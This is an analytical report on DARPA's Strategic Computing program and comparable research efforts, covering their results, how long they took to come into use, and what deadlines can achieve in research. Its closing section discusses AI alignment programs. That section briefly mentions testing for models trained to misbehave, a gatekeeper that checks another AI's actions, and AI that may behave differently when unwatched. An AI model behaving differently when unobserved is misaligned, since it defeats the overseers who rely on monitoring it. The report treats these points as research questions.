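The FGCS project's results were modest compared with the hopes for it. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited the researchers with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and with large gains from parallel processing. But the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged in a *New York Times* story reproduced by San José State University that critics now faulted it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals."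 Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that commercial success was never the aim and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. Their reply defends the project as research, but it doesn't support the view that better planning would have given SC its intelligent machines.

Fifth Generation is therefore evidence that an agreed plan was not enough. It is weaker evidence that the goal was impossible, because the Japanese had committed to logic programming, which may have been the wrong approach, and steady management can keep a program on the wrong approach.

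Britain's Alvey program, also a response to Japan, provides a different test because the government put industry in charge. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) describes a five-year program costing £350 million and due to end in June 1988. It covered chips, software engineering, human-computer interfaces, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems," a name that British researchers chose partly because a damning official review in 1973 had discredited AI. According to Hansard (1983), the record of debates in Parliament, people from industry would staff the directorate, a board of industrialists would supervise it, and industry's involvement would ensure that Britain fully exploited the results.

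In *To every thing there is a season*, Georghiou (2018) looks back on the official evaluation of Alvey, which he helped write. The evaluators found that Alvey had largely met its technical objectives and built up a research community, but their overall verdict was downbeat. Few companies were willing or able to exploit the results, and the leading British participants were losing ground to competitors. A requirement to use British computers instead of better American ones delayed one project. Georghiou also blames the government's refusal to support work close to the market, which left Alvey with little to help bring its results into use.

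Alvey had different objectives from SC, so its technical success can't show that SC's goals were achievable. Hansard (1988) describes Alvey as "pre-competitive" research, meaning work that companies share before they develop rival products. Alvey does undermine the idea that SC's results would have moved smoothly into use if industrial managers had been in charge. It also gives critics of management some support, since a different policy on trained staff, users and investment might have shortened the wait between demonstration and use.

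The closest comparison for the generic expert system is Lenat's own project, Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. Lenat went to MCC, a research consortium of about 20 large American companies that each paid $2 million to $3 million a year, to work on the problems he had been warning about. He ran Cyc for ten years with private money, and his sponsors accepted that the research might take that long to produce results. By his own count, his team solved the three or four big problems he had foreseen and discovered about 136 others. The work was still unfinished when Cyc became a separate company at the end of 1994.

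Lenat had the continuity and patience that SC's contractors lacked, but ten years were still not enough. He is describing his own project, and he chose a particularly laborious approach. Even so, his experience suggests that Teknowledge and IntelliCorp needed more than a steadier sponsor.

### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence for poor management would be a general-purpose expert system that someone else built in the 1980s or early 1990s with the methods of the time. None of these programs produced one. But they all relied on rules or formal logic, so their shared failure may be stronger evidence against that approach than against every approach researchers could have tried then.

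DARPA's contract files could help answer the narrower question of why ABE's parts failed to work together. If nobody had agreed on how to exchange data, a competent manager could have fixed that. If the engineers could exchange data but had no sound way to combine the conclusions of different reasoning programs, they needed an invention. Roland and Shiman's account suggests some of each, with Fikes's departure as evidence of a management problem and Hayes-Roth's missing theory as evidence of a scientific one.

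If enough of the land vehicle's software and the pictures collected from its sensors survive, someone could still run the 1980s vision programs on modern computers. Programs that failed then for lack of speed should now succeed. If the programs still lose the road in shadow, better hardware would not have fixed the problem. Running later vision methods within the limits of a 1987 computer would show whether DARPA's researchers could have used those methods at the time or would have needed better computers first.

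## What Strategic Computing left and when it came into use

Nobody built the general-purpose expert system that SC's planners were counting on, but other parts of the program came into use. The clearest cases are MOSIS, a service that made chips for researchers; computers with thousands of processors; and DART, a program used to plan military transport during the 1991 Gulf War. MOSIS was running before SC began, and DART was not in the 1983 plan.

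The lags below run from the start of work to the first routine use.

| Result | Work began | First working version | First routine use | Lag | SC's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSIS | 1976–1977 | August 1980 | 1981 | 4–5 years | Paid for much of its growth, not its origin |
| Connection Machine | 1981 | By 1987 | About 1988, in research | About 7 years | Large |
| Intel's Touchstone computers | Late 1980s | March 1989 | About 1991, in research | A few years | Large |
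| DART | 1989 | Winter of 1990–91 | 1991 | About 2 years | Shared with a joint Air Force program |
| Self-driving road vehicles | 1984 | May 1985 | October 2020, as taxis | 36 years | Small |

The lags were short partly because MOSIS and the parallel computers were used mostly by other researchers, many of whom DARPA was already funding, so nobody had to persuade a military service or a company to buy them.

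### MOSIS

In the 1970s only large companies such as IBM and Intel could make advanced chips. A factory could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and an outsider might pay tens of thousands for a single wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips. Each company also had its own rules for how close together the parts of a circuit could be.

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) wrote a general set of rules that expressed every distance as a multiple of one unit, λ (lambda). Strips of metal, for example, had to be at least 3λ apart. If λ is 2 microns (millionths of a meter), the minimum gap is 6 microns. If a better factory can use a λ of 1 micron, the minimum gap shrinks to 3 microns and the same circuit takes a quarter of the area. A designer could therefore draw a circuit once and keep using it as factories improved.

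Lynn Conway, then at Xerox, worked with Mead on a textbook of these rules and arranged for designers to share wafers. In the fall of 1979, 124 designers at 11 universities put 82 designs on one wafer. Xerox did not want to keep running the service, so Kahn agreed that DARPA would take it over. He hired the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California to run it. The institute made its first shared wafer in August 1980 and formally opened MOSIS in January 1981, more than two years before the SC plan.

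Sharing production runs made chips affordable. In 1988 a run cost $50,000 to $60,000, but a researcher could buy one small chip from it for $258, so about 200 such purchases would cover the run. DARPA paid the difference when there were too few designs to fill a wafer. MOSIS also made spare copies. If 40 percent of a kind of chip usually came out faulty, it made three copies, which gave the designer a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting at least one that worked.

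MOSIS handled 258 projects in 1981 and 1,790 in 1985. The number fell sharply during DARPA's budget cuts and a worldwide slump in demand for chips, then peaked at 1,880 in 1989. Many projects were student exercises, but some led to major products. Researchers at Berkeley used MOSIS to develop the simplified processors behind Sun's workstations, and James Clark of Stanford used it for the graphics technology he commercialized at Silicon Graphics.

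Roland and Shiman have "little doubt" that MOSIS paid for itself, but they write that it was already having a significant effect on computer research before SC. SC contributed to the later growth, and by 1986 was paying for 53 percent of DARPA's work on dense chips. That figure may overstate SC's contribution, because Kahn might have found the money elsewhere.

MOSIS never made the transition out of DARPA that the agency expected of its projects. Paul Losleben, who had managed it, studied whether a private company could take it over and found that universities accounted for 89 percent of its use in 1986 and commercial customers for 1.5 percent. One firm had tried to sell a similar service and was out of business by 1984. DARPA kept paying for MOSIS. This annoyed chip makers such as Texas Instruments, where Heilmeier was now an executive, because they were competing with professors who got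 free chips and then started companies.

MOSIS planned to offer chips with 1.25-micron features in 1983 but did not do so until 1988.

### Parallel computers

An ordinary computer of the early 1980s had one main processor, which spent much of its time waiting for data to arrive from a separate memory. In 1981 Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, proposed the Connection Machine, in which each small piece of memory would have its own simple processor and the processors would exchange messages. To smooth a picture, for example, an ordinary computer averages each point with its neighbors, one point at a time, while a Connection Machine could give each point its own processor and smooth them all at once. A picture 256 points wide and 256 high has 65,536 points, about the number of processors in the full-sized machine.

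A British company was already selling a similar computer with 4,096 processors, but Hillis wanted many more processors and wanted to use them for AI. He hoped to build a thinking machine so sophisticated "that it could be proud of me." DARPA began paying for a prototype in the fall of 1981, and in June 1983 Hillis helped found Thinking Machines Corporation to sell the computer. SC then paid to build it at full scale and bought machines for other researchers. Military and government laboratories used them for scientific calculations, which suited thousands of processors better than most AI programs did.

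Intel's Touchstone project began with a more ordinary design that used fewer, more powerful processors. Intel followed Squires's method of changing one component at a time. It finished the first prototype in March 1989 and put a faster processor into the second that December. The third prototype, the Delta of 1991, added a communications network based on work by Charles Seitz of Caltech. The fourth was supposed to have 2,000 processors, but researchers liked the Delta so much that they asked for a larger version instead. DARPA resisted because it wanted the Delta only as a test of Seitz's network, but it contributed $9.3 million after a group of users raised money of their own. In May 1991 a Delta with 128 processors reached 8.6 billion calculations a second, beating a record that Thinking Machines had set two months earlier. Intel later sold the design as the Paragon.

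### The turn to high performance computing

Squires had at first insisted that new computers be proven on real applications, and he spent some of his hardware budget on software. Roland and Shiman think he gave up on machine intelligence during the budget crisis of 1986–1987 and began to treat speed as an end in itself. His new goal was a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second by 1996.

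He found a better use for such a machine outside SC. Several federal agencies were planning a joint program in high performance computing, aimed at "grand challenges" such as predicting changes in the climate. Solving these problems took enormous amounts of arithmetic but no machine intelligence. President Bush signed the program into law in December 1991, and by fiscal 1993 DARPA had $275 million of the program's budget of about $800 million, more than any other agency.

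Congress soon asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to look at DARPA's part. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (May 1993) found that software was still "too primitive" to make parallel machines useful. Programmers had to divide a problem among hundreds or thousands of processors and manage the communication between them, without good languages or tools for doing so. The machines had beaten conventional supercomputers on only a few applications. GAO doubted that DARPA would achieve its thousandfold increase in useful computing power by 1996 without more work on software.

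They also criticized how DARPA chose its machines. DARPA had paid Intel and Thinking Machines to develop computers, then helped laboratories get 44 from Intel and 24 from Thinking Machines. It had arranged no major purchases from their current competitors. Researchers and company representatives told GAO that two or three copies of a new design were enough to test it. DARPA had placed many more, which made it harder for other designs to be considered.

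DARPA's 1993 budget for the program included $119.5 million for computing systems and $49.7 million for software and algorithms. The federal program as a whole budgeted more for software and algorithms ($332 million) than for systems ($206.9 million). DARPA could argue that it was supplying the machines while other agencies concentrated on using them. But GAO was most concerned about basic software such as compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions for the machine, and a climate scientist could not be expected to write such software.

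GAO also credited DARPA with having "largely succeeded in proving the overall concept and feasibility" of parallel processing, a finding that critics of the program tend to leave out. Before SC, the auditors wrote, scientists had largely ignored parallel processing and few manufacturers sold it.

DARPA removed Squires in August 1993. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later but survived as a software company. Some people blamed DARPA for protecting the company from the market for too long. Intel had other businesses and could withstand a setback.

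In *Ultracomputers*, the computer designer Gordon Bell (1992) warned against buying the largest machines too early. Chips were improving and manufacturers were competing hard, so he argued that anyone who waited three years could have a computer with a peak speed of a trillion calculations a second for about $30 million. He thought the government would do better to spend the money on training and software. If he was right, DARPA's purchases in the early 1990s gained only a few years' lead. His argument is weaker against SC's spending in the 1980s, when there was much less competition and somebody had to show that the approach worked.

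The largest later customer for massively parallel computing was the Energy Department, which the SC planners had not mentioned. Victor Reis, who directed DARPA in 1990 and 1991, recalled in an interview, *DARPA Director Victor Reis* (2007), that the Defense Department was slow to adopt the technology. In 1993 he moved to the Energy Department, which had to maintain nuclear weapons without testing them and so needed to simulate the explosions. He hired a DARPA program manager to run the computing work and persuaded IBM to compete for it, because he thought small companies could not do the job. Reis was describing his own achievement, but his account supports the claim that SC helped make massively parallel computers practical, although physicists benefited most from them.

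### DART and the savings claims

To move an army, military planners must decide which ships and aircraft will carry which units, how to load them and what route they will follow. In the late 1980s planners did most of this by hand, and planning a large move could take weeks. Steve Cross, one of DARPA's AI program managers, compared the planners to "monks transcribing manuscripts by candlelight." DART used expert-system methods to find problems in a plan and produce alternatives within hours.

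Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 created an urgent need for DART. The developers built a prototype in about eight weeks, and planners used the system to help move the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

People have since made three different claims about how much money it saved:

- **Thirty years of DARPA's AI research.** The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) states that DART "reportedly more than offset" everything the agency had spent on AI in that time. It doesn't say who reported this.
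- **Thirty years of all federal AI research.** Two years later Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited the Commerce Department but extended the claim from DARPA to the whole government. He also left out the word "reportedly." Tate was introducing a volume of papers from the research program that had produced DART.
- **SC's spending on AI.** Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to have contributed enough" to the war to justify that spending. They give no source.

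None of these passages gives the savings in dollars or explains what they were measured against. The sums that DART supposedly repaid also differ widely. Ten years of AI and robotics spending at the levels that DARPA's main computing office budgeted in the late 1980s would total between $300 million and $470 million. The Commerce Department put all federal AI research at about $150 million a year from 1989 to 1994, or about $900 million for those six years alone.

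Planners' time can't account for savings on that scale. Even if DART had replaced 1,000 planners for six months, at $100,000 a year each, it would have saved $50 million. The rest would have to come from using fewer ships and aircraft or from getting troops to the Gulf sooner. Calculating those savings would require an estimate of what the same move would have cost without DART, and nobody seems to have published one.

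Reis's interview is another reason for doubt, because he didn't mention DART. He ran DARPA during the war and was proud of its contribution. He described infrared beacons that stopped American forces from firing on their own vehicles, a computer reconstruction of a tank battle, and the stealth and radar aircraft the agency had helped develop. He was speaking 16 years later and may have forgotten DART, but it would be odd to forget a program that had repaid the cost of three decades of research.

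DART was probably very useful, but the claims about its savings are unsupported. SC also deserves only part of the credit for DART. Around 1990 Barry Boehm, Schwartz's successor, chose it as one of four small applications for SC to fund. According to Tate, it was also the first demonstration from a planning program that DARPA ran with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, which committed some $66 million to research between 1989 and 1998.

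### Driverless taxis

The vehicle research took much longer to reach the public. Carnegie Mellon kept developing its NavLabs after DARPA cancelled the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and DARPA held open contests for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Stanford won the second contest and Carnegie Mellon the third. Google hired people from both teams for the car project it started in 2009, which became Waymo. In October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service with no human driver to the general public in Phoenix, 35 years after Martin Marietta's vehicle first followed a road for DARPA. By 2026 paying passengers could ride in its driverless cars in several American cities. The best reason to credit SC is that it helped build up the group at Carnegie Mellon. But the later cars also needed satellite positioning, much faster computers and decades of further work on vision, so SC probably brought them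 forward by no more than a small part of those 35 years.

### The network that SC left out

Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's networking research, chose to keep his program out of SC, although networking should have been SC's easiest success. The 1983 plan included networking, Kahn had helped design both the ARPANET and the rules that separate networks use to exchange data, and SC's researchers needed to share programs and results.

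Leiner stayed out of Strategic Computing (SC) because he already had enough money and feared that SC would bring congressional scrutiny to a program that needed room to fail. He could also benefit from SC without joining it. SC bought workstations for researchers, manufacturers fitted them with networking hardware that used Internet protocols, and demand for his network grew.

Strategic Computing did not include networking until the late 1980s, and by then the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in government support for it. DARPA also left communications out of its first plans for high performance computing. That looked like a mistake by 1993, when the Clinton administration moved the federal program toward the "information superhighway" and away from Squires's pursuit of speed.

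SC lost a good deal of credit through the omission, but it is less clear that the omission hurt the Internet. Leiner's program was not short of money, and extra attention might have slowed it down. If he had accepted even a little money from SC, its supporters could now list the Internet among SC's results, although the network might have developed in the same way.

### Were the unscheduled results the most useful?

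MOSIS and DART suggest that SC was most useful in areas where its planners had promised little. Kahn approved MOSIS without any military application in mind, and DART came about because of a war that nobody had foreseen in 1983. Parallel computers fit this pattern only partly. The SC plan set target dates for their speed, but their main use was one the planners had not intended.

Some scheduled work did come into use. The Navy relied on FRESH, which was part of a scheduled application, and speech recognition met most of its dated targets before it reached the public as dictation software. Some of the unscheduled spending also went badly. By the end of 1985, SC had spent more than $8 million on more than 100 computers designed for the AI language Lisp. Within months researchers were asking instead for ordinary workstations, which could also run Lisp and cost a third or a quarter as much. Ohlander,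 who ran the purchases, protested that DARPA had only bought what researchers asked for. His defense of DARPA is fair, but it weakens the case for letting researchers choose.

DART was unscheduled only in the sense that DARPA hadn't promised it in 1983. Its developers had a definite user and very little time, so it counts against the view that research goes best without pressure.

The comparison also favors shared services. MOSIS made chips for almost every researcher who applied, so its supporters could point to the designs that succeeded, and nobody blamed it for the ones that failed. An application such as the Pilot's Associate had a single task, and the public could see if it failed.

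More generally, people who trace later technology to government research usually have a reason to find a connection. Waltz, an AI researcher, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that systems for detecting credit card fraud and understanding speech on the telephone "would not exist today" without federal support for AI research. The agencies in the high performance computing program published their own list, *HPCC Program Successes* (1994), which included scientists' use of the new parallel machines. Thinking Machines, which made such machines, filed for bankruptcy the same year. The Commerce Department assessment that praised DART also credited AI research with spreadsheets and e-mail, a claim many historians of computing would dispute.

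The bias can also work against SC. Roland and Shiman found that DARPA's directors never mentioned the program when they listed the agency's successes for Congress. A result that began under SC may therefore appear in DARPA's histories under another program's name or with no program named.

It is also easy to trace a technology back to SC through indirect links. Carnegie Mellon's third NavLab, a van, used a Sparc laptop that did not come from SC. But the Sparc processor was based on Berkeley designs that MOSIS had fabricated, and SC later paid for part of MOSIS. A determined supporter could credit SC with the laptop on those grounds, though a critic could reply that Berkeley had started the work before SC existed.

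One way to limit this problem is to write the list from the 1983 DARPA plan alone, before looking for descendants. DART then drops out, along with the largest claims about savings. MOSIS stays, but SC gets credit for only some of its growth. Speech recognition also stays, though SC shares the credit with SUR and IBM. Parallel computing becomes the program's strongest claim, because DARPA named it in advance and paid for the early machines, and others adopted them, though for physics instead of machine intelligence.

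## What two cases can show about deadlines in research

Neither SUR nor SC put the full system its sponsors wanted into routine use by its end date, so deadlines don't always work. Finding out whether they usually work would require counting successes and failures among comparable programs, including forgotten ones.

### How much two misses count

Suppose optimists think 70 of every 100 research programs with deadlines finish on time, while pessimists think only 30 do. Someone picks two of the 100 at random, and both turn out to be late. The chance of that is about 9 percent if the optimists are right (30/100 × 29/99) and 49 percent if the pessimists are. The result is therefore more than five times as likely if the pessimists are right, which is a large difference for such a small sample.

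But people study SUR and SC because they are well known, not because they were chosen at random. How a program ends affects whether it becomes well known. The table repeats the calculation with invented rates at which programs become well known.

| Which programs become famous | Chance of two misses if 70% are on time | Chance of two misses if 30% are on time | Odds favoring the pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
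| Fame has nothing to do with lateness | 8.8% | 48.8% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 3 in 10 late programs, 1 in 10 punctual ones | 30.0% | 76.1% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 late programs, 3 in 10 punctual ones | 1.1% | 17.5% | 16 to 1 |

The same two misses can thus be weak or strong evidence, depending on which programs people remember. People remember DARPA's biggest successes and its strangest failures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) lists the Internet and stealth aircraft among the agency's successes, and research on telepathic spying and a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam among its less successful work. A program that produced a slightly better sensor two years late would probably be on neither list. Automated voice recognition is listed as a success, although some DARPA managers thought SUR had failed.

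Researchers who study DARPA have trouble avoiding this bias. Cheney and Van Atta chose their nine cases partly because they knew people who had worked on them or because good accounts of them already existed. Several of their interviewees considered their own programs atypical, and Cheney and Van Atta concluded that atypical programs are common at DARPA.

Success stories also tend to come from people with a stake in them. Branwen's *ARPA and SCI* quotes a 2002 article that credits Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the Gulf War, with the claim that DART repaid 30 years of AI spending. If the article is right, the unnamed source for the Commerce Department's version may have been the head of the agency that benefits from the claim. However, Reis did not mention DART in his 2007 interview.

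It is also debatable whether SUR and SC both count as misses. They do under the use test, if SC is judged by its central promise. Under the targets test, SUR is a hit and SC's record is mixed.

A program can miss its deadline and still speed up the work. If a program with a ten-year deadline takes 15 years, but the work would have taken 25 years without it, the program saved ten years. Even an accurate count of the programs that finished on time would mainly measure how well sponsors forecast, not how much time their management saved.

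### The 85 percent figure and better counts

Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA fails 85 percent of the time, but this figure is best treated as a rough impression rather than as the missing count. They give it twice on one page of their conclusion, with "may" the first time and "perhaps" the second. Neither sentence has a note, and they don't define an attempt or a failure. Earlier in the book, they write that most of the ideas IPTO backed came to nothing, but they give no number.

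DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, gave a similar figure in 2025, saying that about 70 percent of the agency's programs don't meet their metrics, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* (2025). His figure is closer to the targets test, but the outlet paraphrased him and gave no method or years. Winchell added that DARPA often reuses parts of failed programs, such as Liberty Lifter, a cargo seaplane that the agency canceled after running into what he called "the limits of physics."

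Richardson (2001), in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, came much closer to a proper count. His team at the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, tried to identify every program DARPA started in fiscal 1991 and traced what became of each one, which avoided choosing programs for their fame. The team picked 1991 because DARPA's technologies typically take 5 to 20 years to get from the start of a program to a fielded system, and because the records were still available.

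Of the 18 programs they found, 12 (67 percent) had passed a product to the military. They had expected about 25 percent. With so few programs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 87 percent, and the year may have been unusual. Five of the programs existed specifically to get technology into military equipment quickly, and four were consortia in which companies shared the cost. Seven of those nine passed on a product, compared with five of the other nine (56 percent). One of the 12 successes was the planning program that had produced DART.

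DARPA paid for the study, which defined success generously. It counted a product as a success if the military had adopted it in a major system still under development, even if no soldier had used it yet. The team did not measure whether programs kept to their schedules. Its only outside benchmark was a survey of commercial product development, from which it estimated that 18 to 25 percent of comparable projects would succeed.

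The count also showed how many successes a list of known ones can miss. Richardson's team had already compiled a list of DARPA products that reached the military in the 1990s. When it investigated the 1991 programs one by one, it found that the list had included only half of their successes.

The high failure figures and the 67 percent don't necessarily conflict, because a program can miss its numerical goals and still produce something the military wants. Meeting the goals doesn't guarantee a buyer either. One 1991 program cut the price of synthetic diamond for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1, but the armed services turned the diamond down because using it would have required redesigning existing equipment.

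More recent records don't resolve the question. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. The auditors could not calculate a reliable transition rate because the agency defined and tracked transitions inconsistently. Even a reliable rate would have excluded programs that DARPA ended early.

None of these rates applies directly to SC, because its applications needed several new components at once. If an application needs five components, each with an independent 67 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 0.67 to the fifth power, or about 13 percent. A sponsor could have a good record with single projects and still be wrong to promise a system that depends on several of them.

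### How long computing research takes to reach a market

Another approach is to ask how long research normally takes to come into use. The best-known work on this question in computing is a diagram that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, first published in 1995. It draws lines from university and industry research to large commercial markets. The latest version found for this report is in the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020).

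A 1999 National Research Council report gives no average lag between basic research and commercial impact. It concludes that the time "varies widely" and can last decades, and that it is hard to predict which research will pay off quickly. Graphical interfaces became common on personal computers in the 1990s, about 30 years after DARPA-funded research at SRI. The Internet matured in the early 1990s, about 20 years after the ARPANET work it grew from. The 21 years from Harpy to connected-speech dictation were ordinary by that standard. But these are different technologies, so the comparison can't show whether SUR's deadline saved any time.

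The diagram has no comparison group either. It starts from successes, so it leaves out research that led nowhere. The Computing Community Consortium (2012) quotes the assignment given to the committee for the 2012 edition, which included identifying new information technology industries worth a billion dollars or more. The committee for the 2020 edition chose its examples as representative and documented them, but it did not compare projects with and without deadlines.

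Lists like this can also make lags look too short, because research that will prove useful later isn't on them yet. Someone who assessed early work on neural networks in 1995 might have called it a disappointment. The National Academies now use it as an example of "resurgence," in which a field stalls and then revives when new methods or resources arrive. The National Research Council concluded from such delays that it can be hard to tell midway through a program whether it is working.

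### What the ARPA-E data measure

The energy agency ARPA-E offers better data on management. *ARPA and SCI* quotes Azoulay and colleagues, who describe work by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney as the only quantitative analysis of an ARPA agency's internal program data. That analysis bears on the findings that ARPA-E's managers often overruled reviewers and tended to end projects that missed milestones.

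Those findings support the claim that ARPA-E's managers chose and steered projects themselves. They don't show that a project reached a result sooner than it would have under another funder, since that would require a comparison with similar projects outside ARPA-E or similar projects inside it without milestones.

Canceling late projects makes the comparison harder still, because nobody learns whether they would have succeeded a year later. The surviving projects will look punctual partly because the slow ones were canceled. A funder could address this by continuing to fund a few randomly chosen projects that had missed a milestone. It could also assign fixed milestones to some new projects and flexible ones to others, then compare how long each group took to reach the same kind of demonstration.

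### What a deadline can shorten

Without such an experiment, the available evidence is more useful for identifying which kinds of delay a deadline could plausibly remove. Paperwork is the easiest, because shortening it requires no scientific discovery. DARPA's program managers told Richardson's team that inviting proposals, choosing one and negotiating a contract could take up to a year, a quarter of a manager's usual four-year term.

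Deadlines also suit projects that combine and test working technology. The Defense Department's Rapid Innovation Program generally gave its projects two years. According to GAO, the department estimated that 85 percent of the projects funded in fiscal 2011, and 78 percent of those funded in 2012, were likely to meet at least four-fifths of their technical goals. This 85 percent is unrelated to Roland and Shiman's. Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon’s Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015) reports that some projects still ran late, leading to requests for extensions. The percentages are the department's own forecasts, and no one ran the same projects without a time limit for comparison.

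Such programs do well partly because of what they choose to fund. GAO found that most of the department's programs for speeding up delivery to users pick fairly mature technology. Similarly, 11 of the 12 successes among the 1991 programs had at least a prototype that worked under realistic conditions when they left DARPA, while five of the six programs without a transition were doing early-stage research. Richardson's team did not record how mature the unsuccessful products were, so the two groups can't be compared directly.

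Managers only partly control handover. A deadline can make developers talk to users early, and all four successful programs for getting technology into equipment had someone who pushed hard for adoption. But the customer also has to want the product. In a random sample of ten DARPA programs, GAO found that the most important factors in a successful transition were demand for the technology and DARPA's sustained interest in the field. Both were generally visible when a program began, before any milestone could have had an effect.

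Luck also affects how research turns out. In the 1970s DARPA developed a sensor for a guided missile that the Army then decided not to buy, so the work would have counted as a failure under a schedule for the missile. But the Army wanted a more accurate artillery shell at about the same time, and engineers toughened the sensor to survive being fired from a gun.

Finding a method that doesn't yet exist is the hardest thing to schedule. *ARPA and SCI* repeats the explanation by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of why they disappointed people in the 1980s: computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had got some details of the networks wrong. A deadline might have pushed researchers to fix the details, and more money could have bought some of the data. But computers a thousand times faster for the same price were at least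 ten years away.

Assembly and invention can be hard to tell apart. Carnegie Mellon invented beam search within SUR's five years, but the university already had Dragon, which recognized connected speech slowly, and Harpy's builders knew what they had to improve. The makers of SC's general-purpose expert system had nothing comparable to start from. It would therefore help a sponsor to ask whether anyone has made each part work at all, even if it is too slow or expensive to use.

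A program that succeeds on time may owe little of its success to its schedule. Roland and Shiman compare Strategic Computing with the programs that built the Atlas and Polaris missiles. In their view, managers created an elaborate structure to sell such programs, and the plan had little to do with daily work. For basic research, they recommend building a broad range of capabilities and leaving others to combine them.

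### Two programs in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems act as people intend, may need answers by a certain date. A method for controlling a powerful system is much less useful if it is developed after the system is built. The deadline depends on how fast other people build such systems, so a sponsor can't simply extend it when the research runs late.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to expand its work. OpenAI conceded that the effort might not succeed, and said that solving the problem would include convincing other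 experts that it was solved. Unlike SUR's advisers, OpenAI set no numerical targets.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. The original deadline falls in July 2027. The team lasted less than a year, so it is poor evidence about whether four years would have been enough.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government based partly on DARPA, took a different approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI program. David Dalrymple, who designed the program, proposed an AI "gatekeeper" that would check another system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world. It would allow an action only if there was a proof that the risk stayed below an agreed limit. The plan also included practical trials, such as running an electricity grid.

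| Program | Closer to assembly | Closer to invention |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Securing computing power; testing whether known methods detect models deliberately trained to misbehave | Supervising systems whose work people can't fully check; training that still holds in unfamiliar situations |
| Safeguarded AI | Software for writing specifications and checking proofs; trials on narrow, well-understood problems | Models of the world accurate enough that a proof says something reliable about real risks |

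A manager could reasonably set dates for most of the work in the middle column. The work in the last column is more like SC's general-purpose expert system, because much of the rest depends on it and nobody knew at the start how to do it. Safeguarded AI's version of the problem also resembles the land vehicle's assumption that the ground was flat, which failed on hills. A correct proof about a model of an electricity grid may not hold for the real grid if the model leaves out a way the equipment can fail.

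AI systems that do research could shorten both assembly and invention, though probably not equally. They can help most where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof or a program that has to pass a test, so they would speed up much of the assembly and some of the invention. It is harder to automate the judgment that a model has left out nothing important, or that a system will behave well when nobody is watching. People would also need some way to trust an automated alignment researcher's conclusions before relying on them to control a more powerful system.
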